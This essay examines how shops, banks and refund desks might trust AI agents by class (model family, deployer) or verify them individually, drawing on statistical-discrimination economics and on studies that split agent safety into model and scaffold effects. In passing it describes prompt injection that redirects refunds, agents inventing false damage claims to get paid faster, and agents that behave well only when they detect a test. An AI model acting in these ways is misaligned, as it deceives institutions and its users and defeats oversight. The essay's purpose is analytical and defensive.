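# Trusting AI Agents by Class or One by One: How Institutions Can Deal with Agents of Unknown Alignment

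## What must an institution decide when an unfamiliar AI agent approaches it?

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model and takes actions for someone, such as buying things, booking appointments or filing requests. Banks, shops, websites and public offices increasingly deal with such agents. They usually cannot observe an agent's alignment, meaning whether it keeps to what its user authorised and to the rules that apply to it, even when breaking them would be profitable or go unnoticed. An institution can judge the agent by its class, such as all agents that run on the same company's models, or it can pay to investigate the individual agent. Economists have long studied the same choice in hiring, where employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be.

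A retailer might receive a message from a customer's AI agent saying that a lamp arrived cracked, with a photograph attached and a request for a refund. Another agent might send much the same message about a lamp that arrived intact. The two requests look alike, each with a valid order number, and the retailer must decide whether to pay, refuse or investigate. It loses the price of a lamp if it pays the false claim, and may lose a customer if it refuses the true one. Investigating takes staff time in both cases, and for a cheap lamp that time may be worth more than the lamp.

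Some retailers accept customers' shopping agents and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Kahn's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) describes an industry panel where the head of a company that makes shopping agents said there was still no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns. Another panellist said that companies were negotiating liability one contract at a time. A customer's agent may also be dealing with another agent instead of a person, since Amazon's cloud business now sells agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

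### The layers of an agent

"Which agent is this?" has several answers because an agent is made of parts that different people control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The framework divides that software into a harness, which runs the loop, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. For simplicity, "scaffold" here means all of that software, including the prompts.

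| Layer | Who can change it | What the refund desk can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that trained the model | The deployer, by moving to another company's model | Usually nothing, unless the deployer discloses it |
| Model version | The developer, by updating it; the deployer or user, by picking another | Nothing directly |
| Scaffold: code, prompts, tools, memory | The deployer; often the user too, by adding tools or instructions | Its effects only |
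| Deployer: the company or person that builds and runs the agent | The user, by choosing another product | A name, if the deployer marks its traffic |
| Instance: one running copy, for example in one session | Anyone who writes text that it reads | The requests it sends |
| User | Nobody, though a thief can borrow the identity | Account, order history, payment details |

An institution can see the bottom of this stack most clearly and the middle, where most of the agent's behaviour comes from, least clearly. Even the bottom is getting harder to see. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* notes that when an agent does the shopping, the merchant sees less of the human and more of an automated request.

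A stable name also doesn't guarantee that the agent behind it is unchanged. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, divide an agent into more parts than the division above does: weights, orchestration code, memory, prompt, tool permissions and running context. They point out that someone can swap any of these parts without changing the agent's outward identity. One name can even cover several agents running on different models. A retailer that was happy dealing with a shopping assistant last month may now be dealing with a different model under the same name.

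The deployer layer can also contain two firms. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to set up their own agents. The seller cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, so neither could give the refund desk a full account of the agent even if it wanted to.

That example comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents thirty prominent agent products from public information. For 21 of them, the Index found no documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. Seven publish stable identifying strings and network addresses that a site can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can confirm where they came from. These figures describe the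 end of 2025 and practice may have changed since, but we can't safely assume that a refund desk knows when it is dealing with an agent.

### Three model families under most products

Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all of the thirty products rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only those three developers and the Chinese ones run their own models. Nine of the thirteen products for business workflows let the customer choose among providers, so an institution that knows a product's name may still not know which model family it is using.

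This concentration both helps and hinders an institution that wants to judge by class. With three big classes, it would gain plenty of experience with each. A retailer that could see the model family would soon have thousands of refund claims per family, where it might have a dozen for some small deployer. But the classes are also very mixed. A careful travel assistant and a badly built coupon-hunter can run on the same weights, and Hu and colleagues read the Index as showing that many products with the same model differ entirely in how their makers have configured them.

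The finding counts products, so a refund desk can't use it to estimate what share of its requests comes from each family. The Index also included only general-purpose products with a large public following or a major company behind them. It would leave out an agent that only files refund claims, as well as one that a fraudster built at home from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

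### Three causes of a bad request

If the claim about the lamp is false, the fault may lie with the model, the user, or someone who has hijacked the agent, and each kind of fault leaves evidence in a different layer.

A misaligned model can make a false claim that nobody asked for. For example, a user wants a refund because a lamp came late, but the agent writes that it "arrived damaged" because it finds that such claims are paid faster. Developers train models against such behaviour with mixed success. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains hard to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to show it reliably across real uses, and that the human ratings used in training can be inconsistent or wrong. It also describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them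 further on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The relevant layer here is the model version, because every instance of that version shares the flaw. One customer's experience is therefore evidence about the next customer's agent, though it is weaker evidence than it looks because tools, memory and prompts also shape what the agent does. With an open-weight model, the developer's name is even less informative, since a deployer can alter the weights without the developer's knowledge.

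A dishonest user can commit fraud with AI even when the model has no fault. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man in Hunan province who used AI to fake pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds without returning the goods, and resold the sound fruit. He did this more than a hundred times, for goods worth over 16,000 yuan, before a court convicted him of fraud. In October 2026 a Dubai café accused a delivery customer of a similar trick, as Husain reported in *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*. As far as the reports show, neither case involved an agent. An agent would mainly save such a person the work of filing each claim.

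Knowing an agent's model family is nearly useless against fraud by users, except that some models refuse to help with fraud more often than others. Tracking activity by user helps, since any clerk would notice a hundred refunds on one account, but only while the user keeps that account. A lawyer whom 肖 interviewed warned that if a platform only closes the account, the same person may return under another.

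In the third case, there may be nothing wrong with either the user or the model. Someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a product review, and the agent reads them while working and follows them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An honest customer's agent could read such a page and then ask the desk to send the refund to a stranger's card. In developers' own tests, which Bengio and colleagues collected for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. The rate had been falling, and those models are now old, so the figure is better evidence that the problem is real than of its current size.

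The decisive facts here are what this copy of the agent has read since it started, and an outsider can see almost none of that. The model version and the scaffold give a rough idea of how easily manipulative text can fool the agent. The user's good record doesn't help to judge this, and it can mislead, because the institution is likely to approve a request from a customer of ten years without much checking.

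In practice the causes overlap. A cybersecurity executive on the panel that Kahn covered expected criminals both to hijack people's legitimate agents and to set up their own agents with stolen identities and card details. In the second case, a dishonest user appears to have an honest person's history. Agents can also make mistakes. Another panellist imagined an agent buying a blazer that its owner never wanted, and said the owner would probably still go to the shop for a refund. That claim would be genuine, and the shop would be wrong to treat it as fraud just because an agent was involved.

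### From class to individual

An institution using class-based trust sets an agent's access by the average record of its class. With individual verification, it spends time or money learning about the particular agent before dealing with it. These approaches are two ends of a range. Amazon's block is at the class-based end because it treats all agents as one class and applies one rule to them. An institution that investigated every claim from scratch would be at the other end.

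Most workable schemes combine judging by class with judging one by one. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted by 肖, proposes that platforms let software decide small, ordinary claims and send frequent refunders, new accounts and large orders to a person, who would compare shipping videos, original product photographs and delivery records. Class would then determine who gets individual attention. Know Your Agent schemes, modeled on banks' "know your customer" rules, check an agent's identity, sponsor and authority. They are also mixed, because an institution that knows who the sponsor is must still judge the agent by the sponsor's record.

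Class information does not drop out once a check has taken place. The reason is Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It starts from the base rate, which here means the share of a class that behaves acceptably. Imagine a class of agents that files 1,000 claims, of which 950 are genuine, a base rate of 95%. The desk runs a photo check that flags 80% of false claims and, by mistake, 10% of genuine ones. (The numbers are invented.) It flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 genuine ones. So among 135 flagged claims, 95 are genuine, about 70%. As a formula:

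$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{genuine})\,P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{genuine})\,P(\text{genuine}) + P(\text{flag} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

On a class with a base rate of 70%, the same check flags 240 false claims and 70 genuine ones, so only 23% of flagged claims are genuine. The sensible response to an identical photograph and test result therefore depends on the class, unless the check almost never errs.

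An agent belongs to many classes at once, such as agents running on Claude, agents from a certain deployer, and agents acting for accounts opened last week. Each class has its own base rate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to start from. Knowing which of the three causes is most common can help an institution choose. For example, a desk whose main problem is repeat fraudsters learns more from the age of the account than from the model family.

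Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision maker judges an individual by group averages because the individual's relevant qualities can't be observed. In discrimination by taste, the decision maker dislikes dealing with the group and would turn its members away whatever they were like. If a refund clerk had complete and free information about each claim, a clerk who had relied on averages would stop using them, but one who resents talking to machines would still refuse. A retailer may also block agents for a commercial reason, such as keeping direct contact with its shoppers, which has little to do with anyone's honesty. All three kinds of refusal look the same from outside. A policy of statistical discrimination can also rest on an average that is wrong.

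### Hidden type, hidden effort and equilibrium

There are two kinds of things the desk cannot see. One is a hidden type, a quality already fixed when the agent arrives, such as a flaw in the model or a user who intends to cheat. Hidden types cause adverse selection, in which the terms on offer affect who accepts them and can attract the worse types. A desk that pays every agent's claim immediately will draw people with false claims. If it then makes everyone wait three weeks, honest customers with small claims may give up first, while somebody running a hundred claims can keep waiting. In the textbook version of adverse selection, the other side knows its own type. That is true of a dishonest user but doubtful for a deployer, who may know no more than the retailer about how the model behaves when unobserved.

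Hidden effort is effort that one party chooses and the other cannot observe. For example, a deployer can pay for filters against planted instructions, but it is tempted to save the money if someone else bears the losses. Economists call this moral hazard. It is a concern with AI agents because one founder on the panel that Kahn covered expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud for now, as they already do for most online card payments. The desk can use better information to deal with a hidden type, but hidden effort depends on who pays when things go wrong.

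In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Suppose the retailer's refund desk refuses every agent that identifies itself. Deployers with honest customers then do better by making their agents look like people using Chrome. As a result, few honest agents identify themselves, and the desk has little reason to start accepting those that do. This equilibrium can last for years, even if the retailer and most of its customers would prefer one in which agents identified themselves and the desk considered their requests.

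## When should an agent be judged by its class, and when checked individually?

Refusing all AI agents can make sense even if it is often the wrong decision. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, gave the example of a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or go out. Always going out will sometimes mean missing a better dinner at the hotel, but it is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough effort and the traveller believes that the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. Phelps offered this as a model of statistical discrimination against black and female job applicants. We can extend the theory to AI agents by replacing applicants with agents, productivity with honesty, and race or sex with the model family or deployer.

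### Weighing a score against the class average

Phelps's employer gives each applicant a test. The score *y* equals the applicant's true quality *q* plus a random error *u*. The employer cares about *q* but sees only the score and the applicant's group. If quality and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of quality is a weighted average of the individual's score and the class average α:

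$$\hat{q} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\alpha, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

Var(*q*) measures how much the members of the class differ from one another, and Var(*u*) measures how noisy the test is. λ ranges from 0, where the score is pure noise and the employer can ignore it, to 1, where the test is exact and knowing the class adds nothing. This simpler form of the model comes from *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977).

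Suppose a bank sets trial tasks for new payment agents and scores each agent from 0 to 100 on how well it follows its instructions. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) One deployer's agents average 80 with a variance of 100, so about two thirds of them lie between 70 and 90. One of these agents scores 96. If the test's errors have a variance of 25, λ is 0.8 and the best estimate is 92.8. If the error variance is 300, λ drops to 0.25 and the estimate to 84. Luck probably accounts for more of a 96 on a noisier test, so the bank's estimate should be closer to the class average of 80.

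The more the members of a class differ, the less weight the class average should get. If all members behave nearly alike, an unusual score is probably a test error, but in a mixed class it probably reflects a real difference. Model families are mixed classes, so the bank should give their averages far less weight once it has a decent test of the individual agent. The bank would have to measure whether the model or the scaffold accounts for more of the differences between agents.

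An institution that can't see an agent's class still relies on an average, but a broader one. Phelps mentions that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned players behind an opaque screen. A jury that can't see which group a player belongs to has to use the average of everyone who auditions. Likewise, a refund desk that can't tell which model an agent runs on has to use the average of all agents.

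The model assumes that test errors are random, which is doubtful for AI agents. Aigner and Cain point out that a constant bias does no harm, since the employer can correct for it. But if some agents behave well only because they detect a test, they will score the same as agents that always behave well, and no correction to the scores would separate the two.

### Why a class that is hard to read can do worse

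Suppose that two classes are equally good on average, but the bank can't test one of them as accurately, perhaps because its agents keep poor logs. High scorers in that class get lower estimates than the accurate test would have given them, as the agent with 96 did, and low scorers get higher ones. For example, an agent that scores 64 gets an estimate of 76 instead of 67.2. These differences cancel out, so both classes have an average estimate of 80.

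Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination, because the two groups would receive the same average pay. Onuchic's survey, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2023), treats the disagreement as one about definitions. Two individuals with the same score can get different treatment even though their groups do equally well.

The cancellation only works if rewards rise in proportion to the estimate. Wages might, but access often doesn't, because a bank either lets an agent make payments or it doesn't. Aigner and Cain show the effect of a cut-off with an extreme case, in which the test measures quality perfectly in one group and not at all in the other. If employers hire only people whose expected quality is above the average the two groups share, they hire half of the first group and nobody from the second.

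The bank's less extreme numbers give a similar result. About 16% of the agents in each class deserve a score above 90. If the bank admits only agents with estimates above 90, it lets in 13% of the easy-to-read class but only 2% of the hard-to-read one, because the hard-to-read class's estimates cluster around 80. If the bank lowers the bar to 70, the advantage reverses, and it admits 98% of the hard-to-read class and 87% of the other. Being hard to read therefore hurts a class when the bar is high but protects its worst members when the bar is low.

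Competition for a few places makes the effect stronger. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which members of one group can send employers more signals of their quality. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group takes every job approaches one. A marketplace that admits only ten shopping agents might therefore choose all ten from the best-documented deployers, even if other agents were just as good.

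Aigner and Cain also add a penalty for uncertainty. An employer who dislikes risk lowers each estimate in proportion to the variance that remains after the test, Var(*q*)(1 − λ). In the bank's case this variance is 20 for the easy-to-read class and 75 for the other, so the hard-to-read class now does worse on average as well. A class that gets less credit for good conduct also has less reason to invest in it, so distrusting a class can help cause the bad conduct expected of it.

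Aigner and Cain doubted that this penalty could be large in labour markets, partly because big firms can spread the risk over many workers. I find that argument weaker for AI agents, because agents that run on the same model version might all make the same mistake at once, which workers rarely do.

### When a check is worth its price

The employer in Phelps's model already has a test score, but an institution must decide whether to pay for a test. Fang and Moro note that Kenneth Arrow, the other founder of the theory of statistical discrimination, made the cost of finding out a condition of the theory.

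Imagine that an agent asks a shop for a $200 gift card. If the purchase is honest, the shop gains *G* = $2. If it is dishonest, because someone stole the card details or the agent acted without its user's permission, the shop has to return the payment and loses *L* = $200. A share *p* of the requests from this class is honest, and a perfect check costs *k* = $0.50. The average result per request is:

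$$\text{Trust: } pG-(1-p)L \qquad \text{Check: } pG-k \qquad \text{Refuse: } 0$$

Checking is better than trusting if the check's price, *k*, is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the fraud that the check prevents. It is better than refusing if *k* is less than *pG*, the honest business that the check saves. The check is worth buying only if both are true.

| Share honest | Honest business saved, *pG* | Fraud prevented, (1 − *p*)*L* | Trust | Check | Refuse | Best choice |
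|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.80 | $1.50 | $0 | Trust |
| 0.98 | $1.96 | $4.00 | −$2.04 | $1.46 | $0 | Check |
| 0.20 | $0.40 | $160.00 | −$159.60 | −$0.10 | $0 | Refuse |

With these prices, the shop should refuse any class that is less than 25% honest (*k*/*G*), trust any class that is more than 99.75% honest (1 − *k*/*L*), and check agents from any class in between. Without a check, it would have to refuse every class below about 99%, including the one at 98%. If the check cost more than $1.98, no class would be worth checking.

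Other fields have similar rules. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule for factories, under which the cheapest policy in certain conditions is to inspect either every incoming part or none. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors use two probability thresholds. They rule out a disease below the lower threshold, treat it without further tests above the upper one, and investigate in between.

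The rule treats *p* as fixed, which is roughly true for factory parts. But fraudsters can respond to the policy, so a shop may want to deter them by randomly checking some requests from a class it otherwise trusts.

### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose the $0.50 check has the same error rates as the photo check described earlier, flagging 80% of dishonest requests and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 requests from the 98% class, it passes 882 honest and 4 dishonest ones. The shop earns $1,764 on the honest requests, loses $800 on the dishonest ones and spends $500 on checks. That leaves $464, or $0.46 per request, compared with $1.46 for a perfect check. Checking is still the best choice, but if the check caught fewer than about 68% of dishonest requests, refusing the class would be better.

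With the imperfect check, only classes that are about 96.9% to 99.6% honest are worth checking, compared with 25% to 99.75% for the perfect check. One missed fraud wipes out the profit on a hundred honest sales, so an imperfect check can't make it worthwhile to deal with a class that has many dishonest members. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* notes that the thresholds doctors use also depend on a test's accuracy, and that imperfect tests are common for tuberculosis.

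The check also flags 98 honest requests and 16 dishonest ones, so most of the customers the shop turns away have done nothing wrong. These honest customers are included in the rule only as $196 of lost profit, though Phelps wrote that "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, distinguish research on which cut-offs serve an employer best from research on how those cut-offs affect applicants. The verification rule addresses the first question, with the shop in the employer's place.

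Some checks miss a lot because they cover only part of what could be wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models an auditor who samples a few claims from a long AI-generated document and passes it if none of them is false. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's activity log. If 2 of 100 logged actions broke the rules and the shop inspects 10 at random, it will miss both about 81% of the time. A clean audit would therefore raise the shop's confidence in an agent from 98%, the rate for its class, to only 98.4%, still below the 99% the shop requires. Since the shop would refuse the agent whatever the audit found, it has no reason to run the audit, even for free.

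### Higher stakes and cheaper checks

A check is useful only if it can change what the institution does next. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI agents that act on stored information. An agent might reasonably use a two-month-old address to ship routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that as mistakes become more harmful, the best decision can change from going ahead, to checking, to declining without a check. In their tests on simulated tasks, a system that chose its checks this way spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs and let slightly more actions go ahead.

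The result also applies to the gift card shop because its choices have the same form. For the 98% class and the imperfect check, the shop should trust if a dishonest request costs less than about $43, check if it costs between $43 and $316, and refuse above that. With a perfect check, it would never need to refuse, however large the possible loss.

In these figures, the gain stays at $2 while the loss grows, as might happen if a criminal could use a small purchase to break into a customer's account. Often the gain grows too. On a $2,000 gift card with a $20 margin, the imperfect check would leave the shop about $9 per request. So higher stakes can make checking a class more or less worthwhile, depending on whether the gain from honest sales grows along with the possible loss.

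Cheaper checks widen the middle range. At 5 cents, a perfect check would be worth buying for any class between 2.5% and 99.975% honest, so the class would hardly matter. But even if an imperfect check were free, the shop would still refuse classes below about 95.7% honest. To replace class-based trust, checks need to become more accurate as well as cheaper.

Distrust can therefore lead to more scrutiny or to less. If a class slips from 99.9% to 98%, the shop starts checking its agents, but if it slips to 20%, the shop stops checking. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern among people. In field experiments, employers put less effort into reading résumés with minority names, while landlords gathered more information about applicants with such names. The paper's explanation is that distrusted applicants get less attention in markets that pick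 out a few good candidates and more in markets that weed out a few bad ones.

### From the class average to one agent's record

An agent that returns under the same identity builds up a record, and the institution can gradually move from judging its class to judging the agent itself. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe what the institution believes about an unknown rate. Beta(98, 2) is roughly what it would believe after 98 honest requests and 2 dishonest ones. Here it describes how honesty varies among the agents in a class that averages 98%. After *n* honest requests from one agent and no dishonest ones, the estimated chance that its next request is dishonest is:

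$$\frac{2}{100+n}$$

Checking stops paying when this chance, multiplied by $200, falls below $0.50. That happens after 700 clean dealings.

| Clean dealings | Chance that the next request is dishonest | Expected loss without a check | Weight on the agent's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $4.00 | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | $2.00 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.5% | $1.00 | 75% |
| 700 | 0.25% | $0.50 | 87.5% |

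The last column is Phelps's λ again, which here equals *n*/(*n* + 100). Weight shifts gradually from the class average to the agent's own record, and the class average still has some weight when the checks stop.

The figure of 700 depends heavily on how alike the agents are. If the class average stays at 98% but its members vary much more, as in Beta(9.8, 0.2), 70 clean dealings are enough. If the agents are nearly identical, as in Beta(980, 20), it takes 7,000. The amount of data the shop holds on the class doesn't affect these numbers. The shop might know the average very precisely from a million purchases and still learn a lot from one agent's record, because the agents differ.

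A single dishonest request would raise the total needed from 700 dealings to about 1,100. The order of events makes no difference in this model, but *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) found that it affected how much AI agents trusted their teammates. Teams of four played a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. When a teammate was consistently reliable, four of the six models checked its work roughly 60–85% less than copies with no memory of earlier games did. Trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it had first formed, and two failures in a row generally caused more lasting suspicion than two far apart.

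There were few runs, and the game's payoffs are very different from a shop's. Still, an institution that lets an AI agent decide when to check other agents should test how quickly that agent starts checking less. Too much checking also hurt performance. The model that never learned to trust its teammates did worst whenever one of them had failed, mostly because its team waited too long to act.

The calculation assumes that the agent's behaviour is stable. If the deployer switches to a new model, the old record is weaker evidence. A shop that counted only half of the 700 clean dealings would put the expected loss at $0.89 and start checking again. A fraudster might also behave well for 700 small purchases to cheat on a large one, so a record earned on $200 gift cards should not automatically cover a $20,000 order.

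The calculation also works only if an agent has a persistent identity, which many agents lack. *Private Again* (2026), an article on discrimination law, describes the agent as a shell with "no stable identity to profile". The shop must also eventually find out which requests were dishonest, or it will count undetected frauds as honest requests.

If the identity does persist, the verification rule undervalues checks because it leaves out their future benefit. Suppose that each agent in the 20% class is either always honest or always dishonest. Checking a newcomer loses 10 cents on average, but one newcomer in five turns out to be honest, and the shop can then serve that agent without further checks. If each honest agent comes back just once, the return visits bring in an average of 40 cents per newcomer, so the shop should check agents in this class, which it would refuse under the rule.

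### Classes within classes

A household agent that buys one gift card a week would need more than thirteen years to reach 700 clean dealings, while a deployer whose agents make thousands of purchases a day could reach that number in a morning. So it makes sense to keep records at several levels, such as the model family, the deployer's product and the user's account. These classes are only roughly nested, since some products let customers switch between model families.

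The shop can apply the weighted average at each level in turn. It can start a new deployer at the average for its model family, adjust that estimate as the deployer's own record grows, and use the result as the starting point for each of the deployer's accounts. Suppose a new deployer has made 12 clean purchases and no bad ones. If the rates of clean purchases among deployers in the family follow a Beta(98, 2) distribution, the better estimate of this deployer's rate is 98.2%, and the shop should keep checking. A shop that looked only at the deployer's perfect raw record would stop.

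Seen this way, individual trust is class-based trust with a very narrow class. Aigner and Cain ask in a footnote whether a test score is really a person's own characteristic or just marks the person as a member of the group with that score. Similarly, a shop that trusts an agent because of its 700 clean purchases is relying on how agents with such records usually behave.

Dividing a class more finely is useful if it changes the decision for some of its members. Suppose 80% of the requests from the 98% family come through a deployer whose agents are 99.9% honest, and the rest come through one whose agents are 90.4% honest. A shop that knows only the family checks every agent and, with a perfect check, earns $1.46 per request. If it can tell the deployers apart, it can trust the first, check the second, and earn $1.70. Knowing the deployer is therefore worth up to 24 cents per request. If the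 two deployers' agents were 98.5% and 97.5% honest, the shop would check both groups anyway and gain nothing from telling them apart.

When classes are nested, an institution must also decide how widely to recheck agents after one fails. After a teammate's early mistake in Chen's game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on that teammate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the whole team. Either response could be right for an institution, depending on the cause. If a user lied about a refund, the shop should check that account more closely, but if the model version generated the false claim on its own, the shop should recheck every agent that runs on it.

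## How much does the underlying model reveal about how an agent will behave?

Two agents that run on the same model can behave differently because their scaffolds differ. If these differences in behavior are small, a model's record is a good guide to every agent built on it, including one that a refund desk has never dealt with. If they are large, the desk learns more by keeping records for each product or deployer.

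### Splitting the differences

To separate the two influences, researchers run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. In this invented example, each cell shows how often a combination breaks a rule:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Model B | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Average | 9% | 15% | 12% |

The models' averages lie 6 points on either side of the overall 12%, and the scaffolds' averages lie 3 points on either side. If the two effects simply added up, Model A in Scaffold 1 would break a rule in 12 − 6 − 3 = 3% of cases. The actual rate is 4%, and the extra point comes from the pairing. In general, the rate for model *m* in scaffold *s* is:

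$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is the model's effect, *b* is the scaffold's and *c* is the pairing's. Variance is an average of squared differences, so the shares are calculated from the squared effects. The squares are 36 for the model, 9 for the scaffold and 1 for the pairing, which gives shares of 78%, 20% and 2%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this kind of split to medical tasks, adds a fourth share for chance differences between repeated runs. If each combination runs only once, the pairing's share includes those chance differences.

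A desk that knows only which model an agent uses will miss the effects of the scaffold and of the particular pairing of model and scaffold, which together make up 22% of the variance here. The larger those two shares are, the more weight λ the desk should give an agent's own score relative to the class average. A large pairing share is especially awkward, because good records for a model and for a scaffold would then be weak evidence of how the two behave together. The desk would need a record for each combination, which in practice usually means each product.

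### Evidence from coding ability

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on 500 real software problems. The model accounted for 53% of the variance in the agents' ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing of the two for 9%.

That split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, the data can't separate their effects, so the split depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions. Bulut therefore removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In the 35 runs left, the model's share was 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%. These figures are still rough, since the interval for the model's share runs from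 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a second test in which models and scaffolds overlapped much more, gave shares of 88%, 8% and 4% over 143 runs, with an interval of 82% to 93% for the model.

Bulut also held back some of the runs and predicted their scores from other runs of the same models and scaffolds, which is close to the problem an institution has with an unfamiliar agent. On SWE-bench, predictions based on both the model and the scaffold were off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the scaffold helped slightly, reducing the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

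All of this concerns ability, but a capable agent may still break rules. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that models of similar competence could differ markedly in safety. An agent can also complete its task and cause harm in the same run, so a record of completed tasks is poor evidence of good conduct.

### Evidence from safety tests

The most complete safety data come from *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models in each of four scaffolds on 328 workplace tasks, each containing a planted attempt to misdirect the agent. In 68% of the 6,560 runs, the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe, and 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task.

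Zhou and colleagues' main comparison leaves out safe runs in which the agent may never have come across the planted content. On that measure, the models' rates of unsafe behaviour ranged from 60% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the scaffolds' rates ranged only from 73% to 79%. They don't break down the variance, but their 20 results imply shares of about 94% for the model, 3% for the scaffold and 3% for the pairing. Guessing each combination's rate from the overall average would typically be off by 12 points. Knowing the model would cut that error to 3 points, while knowing only the scaffold would leave it at 12.

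This fits poorly with the paper's own conclusion that safety depends on how the model and scaffold work together "rather than on either component alone". Qwen3.7-Plus was the safest model in all four scaffolds, so an institution that could see only one label should have chosen the model's. The scaffold still mattered, since no scaffold was the safest with every model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 83% in the OpenClaw scaffold to 94% in Codex.

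*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with less data. It tested agents on ordinary tasks along with 263 risky add-ons from public marketplaces. Only two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5.1, ran in both the Codex and Claude Code scaffolds. Changing the scaffold shifted the rate of unsafe actions by 2 to 3 points, while changing the model shifted it by 9 to 15.

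The scaffold mattered much more in a fourth test. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of three scaffolds, on 128 cases in which untrusted material contained a harmful instruction. GLM-5.2 carried out the instruction in 12.6% of runs in one scaffold and 54.7% in another. The results imply that the model accounts for about 66% of the variance in these rates, the scaffold for 18.5% and the pairing of the two for 15.5%. Knowing the model would reduce the typical error in predicting a rate from 21 percentage points to 12, which is still large. The cases centre on jobs that the scaffold handles, such as permissions and stored memory, which may partly explain why the scaffold mattered more in this test.

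| Study | What it measured | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench core | Coding ability | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench | Coding ability | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unsafe actions | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Harmful instructions carried out | 66% | 18.5% | 15.5% |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used questions instead of tasks. Six models answered four sets of safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The model explained 1.5% of the variance and the scaffold 0.5%. Both shares are small because the analysis uses single pass-or-fail answers, which vary widely from question to question, whereas the table uses scores that pool many tasks. The ratio between the two shares is therefore easier to compare with the table than their sizes. Here too the model explained more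 than the scaffold, by a factor of about three.

The choice of question set explained far more, 15.1%. Another 1.9% came from models doing well on some sets and badly on others, which is more than came from overall differences between models. Averages also hid the large effects of some pairings of model and scaffold. One scaffold breaks a question into parts and gives them to separate calls of the same model. On questions about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

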